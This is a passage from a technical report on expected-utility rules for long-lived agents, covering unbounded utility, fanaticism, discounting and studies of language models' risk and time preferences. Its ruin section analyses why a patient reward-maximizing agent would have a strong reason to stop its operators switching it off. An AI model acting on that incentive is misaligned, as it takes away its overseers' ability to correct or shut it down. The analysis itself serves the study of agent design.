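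For each program that sets one of these records, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, then runs the program and shows the agent a string of perceptions worth at least as much as the program's output. Each such environment has probability at least 1/q(n) for some computable function q. B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, so infinitely many of these environments each add at least one unit to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge.

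More evidence doesn't help, because all these environments fit the data. Comparing policies by subtraction doesn't help in general either. The environments in the proof give the same reward whatever the agent does, so their rewards would cancel, but other environments give a reward only if the agent takes a particular action. The same argument gives infinitely many large differences in favour of each action.

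De Blanc considers four ways out:

- **Let utility depend on something other than perceptions.** The theorem then doesn't apply, and an agent that values people's lives arguably should care about the people instead of its perceptions of them. But de Blanc notes that the argument may extend to other utility functions, and a short program can also describe a world with an enormous population.
- **Use an uncomputable utility function.** If the utility of a perception sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, it is unbounded but has a finite expectation, because complex sequences tend to come from environments with long programs. Few designers would want an agent with this goal, and the agent could not calculate its own utility.
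- **Consider fewer environments.** The designer can exclude those whose rewards grow too quickly, but the agent can then never learn that it is in one of them.
- **Bound the utility function.** De Blanc calls this perhaps the simplest approach. It guarantees that expected utilities converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives an earlier and shorter proof for an agent whose utility depends on a single output of its environment. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

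Discounting is therefore enough only if rewards are bounded. Otherwise the next step can bring an arbitrarily large reward, which the discount hardly reduces.

With bounded rewards and no discounting, every entry of the expected stream exists, but the agent may still be unable to compare its options. Suppose hypothesis n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. If it is true, action a (for odd n) or action b (for even n) yields one unit of reward per step from just after step 2^(n²) through step 2^((n+1)²), and there are no other rewards. The expected lead of a in total reward is then 7 units at step 16, −117 at step 512 and 8,011 at step 65,536, and it keeps changing sign with growing swings. Catching-up and the limit-discounted criterion leave the two actions unranked, while average reward counts them as equal.

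### The devil's deals

An agent whose expected utilities converge still has to decide how much risk a larger prize is worth. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the prize by ten and its probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 happy years with a probability below one in 10²¹.

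Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have at least one of three properties:

- *Timidity*: however small a reduction in probability has to be to count as slight, there are cases where no increase in a finite payoff can make up for a slight reduction.
- *Recklessness*: for any certain payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff is large enough that getting it with that probability is better. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
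- *Non-transitivity*: A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory is not timid, there is always an acceptable next trade, and a finite chain of trades can lower the probability of winning to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

The rules in this report divide in the same way. If each happy year is replaced with one step at which the agent receives one unit, an agent that doesn't discount makes all 50,000 trades, because each one multiplies its expected total by 9.99. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the first five tickets at 1, 9.6, 63.3, 99.7 and 99.6 units, so it makes three trades and refuses the fourth.

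If the devil never stopped offering, the undiscounted agent would keep trading and never use a ticket, much like the agent that waits forever to collect a growing reward. An agent with intransitive preferences could make all 50,000 trades and then pay to get its first ticket back. Beckstead and Thomas don't discuss intransitivity at length, but they accept that their argument could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

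### The costs of bounded utility

Suppose an agent's total reward S has utility S/(S + M), where M is the total that earns half of the maximum utility. An endless reward then has a utility of 1, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 0.000001. If M is a million, 1,000 units for certain are worth about 0.001, and the agent refuses the gamble. It would accept only if M were about a billion or more.

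This agent's choice also depends on what it has already collected. Once it has about 999 million units, another 1,000 add so little utility that it prefers the gamble, although neither option can change its past. Beckstead and Thomas object to this kind of dependence in ethics. They argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty cannot become trivial because things went well long ago in remote galaxies. Wilkinson makes the same objection with an example about ancient Egypt.

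An exponential utility function, 1 − e^(−S/M), avoids the simplest version of this problem. Any reward already collected multiplies the utility gains from both options by the same factor, so it cannot change the agent's choice. But value that exists whatever the agent does can still matter if it is correlated with the gamble. Suppose that, with probability p, n good lives will exist in another galaxy whatever we do. We can create either N more lives in that same case, or n lives in a different case that has probability q. Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid theory must sometimes deny that creating the N lives is better, even when N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q.

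Bounded utility can also make an agent extremely cautious when the chances are not small. In another example by Beckstead and Thomas, an agent chooses between two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years already bring utility close to its limit, the extra hour of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

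A bound also doesn't rule out every strange gamble on an unlikely outcome. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that someone faked the records of its happy past. If the records are accurate, the total value is already near the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A timid theory may therefore recommend helping only a few people, and only in the unlikely event that the records are false.

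For an agent with an endless future, the worst problem with bounding the total is that it makes infinite totals indistinguishable, which the other rules were meant to avoid. The streams (1,1,1,...) and (2,2,2,...) both have infinite totals, so both get the maximum utility of 1, and the agent is indifferent between them. Using hyperreal totals in the formula restores the ranking, but the difference in utility is only infinitesimal. The agent would then refuse to swap a certain (1,1,1,...) for a 99.9999% chance of (1000,1000,1000,...).

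Discounting bounded rewards avoids most of these problems. It limits the total value of the future but still adds up rewards from different dates, so a reward at one date never changes what a reward at another is worth. It also ranks (2,2,2,...) above (1,1,1,...). However, rewards far enough in the future hardly count, as described in the section on discounting.

### Ignoring small probabilities

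A designer could instead leave utility unbounded and have the agent ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call this *Nicolausian discounting*, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and argue that the usual version fails because which outcomes the agent ignores depends on how finely one describes them. Ten years of happy life may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny one, so an agent that lists the outcomes in enough detail ignores them all.

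One proposed improvement, *tail discounting*, has the agent order the outcomes from worst to best and use the extremes only to break ties. The agent's choices then no longer depend on how the outcomes are described, but they depend heavily on the threshold. Improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it. An agent that estimates probabilities from data can rarely tell which side of the threshold they fall on.

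A threshold also makes the agent's choices depend on whether it faces gambles one at a time or together. An agent that ignores chances below one in 100,000 refuses the one-in-a-million gamble every time. But a bundle of a million independent gambles of this kind has a 63% chance of at least one win, so an undiscounted agent with this threshold accepts the bundle, giving up a billion units in total. The same flaw would let it ignore a small risk of permanent loss at every step.

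### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that the alternatives are worse than fanaticism. People's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

A more formal argument starts from *Scale Independence*, the principle that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same positive number should not change their ranking. The agent with utility S/(S + M) violates this principle. If M is a million, it prefers a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 units to 0.0001 units for certain. But if both prizes are multiplied by ten million, it prefers the certain one. Wilkinson proves that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either violate Scale Independence or accept the kind of extreme sensitivity to tiny changes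 in probability that tail discounting produces.

Wilkinson's strongest objection concerns uncertainty about things the agent cannot affect, such as how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilization. If this uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both options makes a long shot stochastically dominate a safe reward. A Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is wide enough if its scale is at least the safe reward divided by the probability of the long shot. For a safe reward of 1,000 units and a one-in-a-million long shot, a scale of a billion units is enough. Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts Stochastic Dominance must then choose the long shot, even though they know they would stop preferring it if they learned the truth about the Indus Valley, whatever it was.

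This is a serious objection to a moral theory that adds up all value in the universe, but an artificial agent can avoid it. The argument works only if the background value could be arbitrarily bad. If the background value has a lower limit, the safe option has a better worst outcome than the long shot, so the long shot cannot dominate it. The background value always has such a limit for an agent that counts only its own rewards, none of them negative.

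Bradley Monton objects to expected value theory on the grounds that people live only once, so a person who takes long shots will probably never win one. Wilkinson replies that the world as a whole contains countless decisions. An agent that runs forever doesn't need this reply, because if it accepts an endless series of independent one-in-a-million offers, it is certain to win eventually, after giving up a billion units on average. But many long shots are not independent. For example, if the laws of physics rule out an endless future, every attempt to create one will fail.

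Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas use a version of the St. Petersburg game to show that a reckless theory must violate at least one of two compelling dominance principles. They also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. In their example, a civilization at the limits of technology can build a finite utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, though almost certainly no such way exists. A civilization that is reckless in this sense will probably devote nearly all its resources to the search and continue as long as the probability of success stays above zero.

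Tiny chances of infinite payoff might cancel out in ordinary choices. There is no obvious reason to think that buying cake is more likely to lead to an infinite payoff than buying ice cream, so the two probabilities may be equal. But they have to be exactly equal, because for an agent that doesn't discount, even a difference of one in 10¹⁰⁰ outweighs every finite consideration. An agent that learns its probabilities from data will rarely find exact ties, and anyone who can slightly change its estimates can control what it does.

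For most artificial agents, this vulnerability seems to outweigh Wilkinson's arguments against limits. Of the limits considered here, discounting bounded rewards has the smallest drawbacks, especially if the discount reflects a real chance that the agent will stop. Discounting protects the agent only while the expected number of remaining steps is well below what the agent must give up to take a gamble, divided by the gamble's chance of success.

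A designer who is unsure whether utility should be bounded cannot resolve the question by combining bounded and unbounded utility functions. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that is uncertain which of several utility functions is correct and maximizes expected utility in its own choices. If the agent also prefers any option that scores higher on at least one of these functions and lower on none, its overall utility must be a weighted sum of all of them. If it gives a weight of 99.9% to a bounded function and 0.1% to one that places no limit on the value of finite payoffs, the sum is also unbounded. The agent will therefore still gamble on a tiny chance of a large enough payoff.

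## Long-horizon choices: ruin, growth and sparse rewards

The gambles so far happen once. An agent with no end date also makes choices in which a risk, a growth rate or a delay compounds at each step. Three examples show how the rules differ on such choices.

- Ruin: the agent can earn one unit per step forever, or 100 units per step with a 1% chance after each step that all reward ends.
- Growth: the agent holds a stake of one unit. Each round, the stake doubles with probability 0.6 and otherwise disappears. The agent can cash out before any round.
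- Hibernation: the agent can use all its energy now for 1,000 units, or sleep for longer and longer periods and collect one unit at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

The table shows what each rule recommends when the agent compares expected streams.

| Rule | Ruin | Growth | Hibernation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.99 | Risky option | No best time to cash out | Use the energy now |
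| Quadratic discounting | Risky option until age 9,900 | No best time to cash out | Use the energy now, until an age with 302 digits |
| Average reward | Safe option | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Catching-up, overtaking, Gale's criterion, limit-discounted criterion, hyperreal sums | Safe option | No best time to cash out | Hibernate |

### Ruin

The risky option yields 100 units at the first step, 99 expected units at the second, 98.01 at the third and so on, for a total of 100/0.01, or 10,000 units. The safe option's total passes the risky one's at step 10,000 and keeps growing, so every undiscounted rule ranks the safe option higher. Comparing expected differences gives the same ranking, because the risky option is certain to end eventually and then falls behind by an infinite amount.

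With geometric discounting, the risky option is worth 100/(1 − 0.99γ) and the safe one 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, these values are about 5,025 and 100. The safe option is worth more only when γ exceeds about 0.9999.

A quadratic agent that can switch options at any step weighs 99 extra units now against a 1% chance of losing everything later. At age k, the gain is larger as long as 99/k exceeds 0.01, so the agent takes the risk at every step until it is 9,900 steps old. It plans to become cautious then, but its chance of surviving that long is about one in 10⁴³.

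The same calculation gives the most reward an agent would give up to protect itself. Suppose it earns one unit per step and faces a single 1% chance of stopping for good after the current step. To remove that risk, an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up at most 0.99 units, and one with γ = 0.9999 about 100. An undiscounted agent would give up any finite amount, even if the risk were one in 10¹⁰⁰. This is the same fanaticism as before, now applied to avoiding the loss of an endless future.

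For an artificial agent, the risk of ruin includes the chance that its operators will switch it off. A patient agent that collects reward only while it runs therefore has a strong reason to prevent this. If it instead lost one unit of reward at every step, it would accept any finite loss to be switched off.

An unavoidable background risk weakens this motive because it acts like a discount. If this risk exceeds about one in 9,900 per step for both options, even an undiscounted agent takes the 100 units.

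A patient agent may also choose the risky option if it isn't sure that option is dangerous. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that the risky option is harmless. The expected reward from that option then never falls below two units per step, compared with one for the safe option. Every undiscounted rule therefore recommends the risky option, even though the agent thinks it has a 98% chance of ending in ruin.

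If the agent is sure there is some risk but doesn't know how much, the result can reverse. Suppose it considers every risk between zero and 2% equally likely. Ord puts the expected lifetime under such uncertainty at around log ω, one of the smaller infinities. The risky option's expected total then grows roughly like 5,000 times the natural logarithm of T, and the safe total, T, still overtakes it at around step 36,000.

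But the safe option may also carry an unknown risk. If that risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 0.1%, the safe total grows only like 1,000 times the logarithm of the horizon, and the risky option wins. The agent's choice then depends on how much probability it gives to risks very close to zero, and no finite amount of experience can measure such risks well.

### Growth

Each round multiplies the expected value of the stake by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. After 20 rounds, the agent has a one-in-27,000 chance of holding about a million units, for an expected value of 38. Cashing out after 21 rounds has a higher expected value, so an undiscounted agent finds no best time to stop, as with the bounded prize that an earlier agent postponed forever. Here, though, an agent that never cashes out is certain to lose its stake.

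Geometric discounting multiplies the value of waiting one round by γ, so the agent stops only if 1.2γ is below one, that is, if γ is below 0.833. An agent with γ = 0.99 sees its discounted value rise by 18.8% per round and keeps playing. It would cash out only if expected growth were below about 1% per round. An agent with quadratic weights never stops, at any age, because the weights shrink more slowly than 1.2 to the power n grows. Even at age one, it would rather play 36 rounds than cash out immediately.

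A limit on the stake gives the agent a best time to stop, but it doesn't make the agent cautious. If the stake cannot exceed 1,024 units, an agent with γ = 0.99 plays all ten rounds needed to reach the limit, even though it has a 0.6% chance of getting there.

An agent can do better than any fixed stopping date by cashing out at random. Suppose it rolls a die before each round, cashes out on a six and otherwise plays. Its chance of still having a stake after n rounds is (1/2)^n, and the stake is then 2^n, so the expected payout at every step is 1/6. This gives the expected stream (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, ...), although the agent gets paid at most once and has a two-in-three chance of getting nothing.

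Catching-up with expected streams therefore ranks this plan above a guaranteed 0.1 units per step forever. But every possible outcome of the plan has a finite total, so the guaranteed stream is certain to turn out infinitely better, and an agent that compares expected differences chooses the guaranteed stream. Hyperreal values again depend on how the agent orders the sum. Adding the plan's expected payouts by date gives ω/6, which is more than the guaranteed stream's ω/10. Adding them by size of prize, as Ord does for the St. Petersburg game, gives only about (log₂ ω)/6, which is less than ω/10.

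An agent that can bet part of its stake has a much safer way to grow. Using a method that the engineer John Kelly proposed in 1956, it would bet a fifth of its money each round. After 1,000 rounds, its median result is more than 500 million units, whereas an agent that bets everything each round has about a one-in-10²²² chance of having any money left. But the expected stake grows by only 4% per round under Kelly's method, compared with 20% when betting everything. For any fixed cash-out date, all the rules except average reward therefore recommend betting everything. To get Kelly's method, the designer has to change the utility function, for example to the logarithm of the final stake.

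### Hibernation

Ord discusses a plan the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 for living forever on a finite supply of energy. Periods of activity of fixed length would alternate with periods of hibernation that grow exponentially, so the energy would support infinitely many years of conscious experience. Ord gives this future a value of around log ω, "quite an impoverished infinity" next to constant activity, although people usually take the two to be equally valuable.

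The simplified version above produces the earlier stream with rewards only at powers of two, whose average reward is zero. If the periods of sleep triple instead of doubling, the average is still zero, so the average-reward rule ranks the two streams equally, even though tripling leaves the agent with only about 63% as many rewards by any late date.

The other undiscounted rules rank hibernation above any finite total, but hibernation can take a very long time to exceed that total. It matches an immediate reward of 1,000 units at step 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and exceeds it at step 2¹⁰⁰¹. The same rules rank hibernation below any constant positive reward per step, however small. For example, a reward of 0.001 units per step gives a larger cumulative total than hibernation from step 13,001 onward.

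An agent certain to get this sparse future would also give it up for a one-in-a-million chance of one unit at every step, because the gamble's expected total permanently exceeds the sparse future's total after about 24 million steps. So the agent is fanatical about larger infinities even when its safe alternative is also infinite.

The hibernation plan is worth about 5.4 units with γ = 0.99 and about 12 with γ = 0.9999. Doubling the horizon adds only one unit, because it brings in only one more reward. The plan is also fragile. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed at each step, asleep or awake, it can expect to collect fewer than 19 units.

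Hibernation has a low value only if we count steps in calendar time. If the agent's clock runs only while it is awake, the plan produces (1,1,1,...), and all the rules treat it like constant activity. Calendar time seems better when an outside event could end the agent's run, since that could also happen during sleep.

### Long-run choices in an infinite universe

All three examples assume that an agent's choice can affect infinitely many steps. Tarsney and Wilkinson ask how often this is true, and whether an infinite universe undermines longtermism, the view that which action is best depends mainly on effects on the far future. They consider someone who adds up value impartially and is neutral about risk.

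Their main tool is a principle that nearly all the proposed rules imply. It compares two options across the locations where value can arise, which may be people or points in time. For each location and each possible value there, one subtracts the second option's probability of producing that value from the first's, then multiplies the result by the value. If the sum of these products is positive in whatever order one adds them, the first option is better. When a choice changes the prospects of only finitely many locations, the others add zero to the sum, so the option with the higher expected total across the affected locations is better.

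Tarsney and Wilkinson think most real choices are close to this case. Nothing travels faster than light, and the universe will probably become unable to support life as we know it, so we can seemingly influence only a finite region. Some versions of the standard cosmological model allow random fluctuations to produce conscious brains forever after that. Our actions may affect which brains appear, but we cannot predict how, so the probabilities are the same for every option and cancel out.

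There are exceptions, because our descendants might learn to create new universes or to perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. Anything that improves humanity's chances of survival would then also make an infinite future more likely. Suppose an action raises the probability of an endless population, with one unit of value at each location, from 0.50 to 0.51. The expected gain is 0.01 units at each of infinitely many locations, which outweighs any finite loss. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that such effects strengthen the case for longtermism, because they almost certainly lie in the far future.

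Their principle cannot rank some other choices. In one example, an action raises the chance of (2,6,2,6,...) from 50% to 51% and lowers the chance of (3,4,3,4,...) by the same amount. The expected change is −0.01 at every odd location and +0.02 at every even one, so the sum depends on the order. If the locations are successive dates, the action is an improvement under catching-up, because the cumulative change (−0.01, 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and so on) is never negative after the first date. If the locations are people with no natural order, there may be no answer.

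Tarsney and Wilkinson call their results "mixed and uncertain". If the right rule can compare most real options, the case for longtermism still holds or becomes stronger. If it leaves most of them unranked, they see that as a good reason to abandon impartial addition. They consider discounting and ignoring small probabilities as solutions, but think these have worse drawbacks. They think the greatest difficulty may come from options with unbounded finite effects and no finite expected value, such as the die-rolling plan above.

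This suggests that a single artificial agent can use ordinary expected totals for choices that affect only a known, finite stretch of its run. The rule for infinite streams matters when a choice changes the agent's chance of continuing indefinitely or the reward it will receive if it does.

### How language models trade off time

Several groups have measured how language models choose between earlier and later money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and $500 to $30,000 one to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

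An agent that discounted this way could abandon its plans, as in the earlier choice between $100 and $110. It would also choose safety in the ruin example, however impatient it was in the short run, because hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum. But we can't infer the curve's shape at longer delays from delays of up to five years.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-item questionnaire to estimate language models' hyperbolic discount rates. The rates were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after at least 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. Step-by-step reasoning made a four-billion-parameter model more impatient and an eight-billion-parameter model more patient.

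In a second test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, after being told when the outcome would be judged. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of where that option appeared in the prompt. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple heuristic that failed at longer horizons.

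Instructions can also change a model's apparent patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future.

### How language models handle risk

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were competent and consistent enough to give meaningful results. They asked the models for advice on choices between a sure payment and a chance of a prize. With prizes of $10, models often just calculated expected values and picked the option with the higher one. With prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion, each of the 29 was risk averse on average. On average, the models valued the gamble the same as a sure payment 32% below its expected value,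 ranging from 5% below for Grok 4.3 to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one question, the user could choose between a 1% chance of $10 million, worth $100,000 in expectation, and $30,000 for certain. In the sample answers, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, while Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the sure payment. One of Claude's reasons was that the user couldn't repeat the gamble often enough for the average to matter.

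These answers are far from the all-or-nothing betting in the growth example, but refusing a gamble over money is compatible with maximizing expected utility, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. The lottery results also failed to predict how risky a model's advice was on real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to change careers, though answers to a questionnaire about everyday risks did.

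Two other studies found risk aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of the nine models preferred a sure payment to a gamble with the same expected value, taking the gamble in 11% to 38% of such trials. GPT-4o mini took it in 57%. The models weighed losses 0.9 to 1.6 times as heavily as equal gains, while people weigh them about twice as heavily.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. All were risk averse, but the strength of their aversion varied almost fourfold. By the paper's estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would choose a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and Ministral 3 would choose the reverse. Swapping the order of the options, or adding a third that was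 clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another.

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched both. A designer can therefore set a model's attitude to risk in single choices of a familiar kind. Repeated decisions may be harder. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models search for a job by accepting or rejecting a series of offers, and estimated discount factors from their decisions. The models' preferences were less consistent and more fragile in this task than in one-off choices about dividing money.
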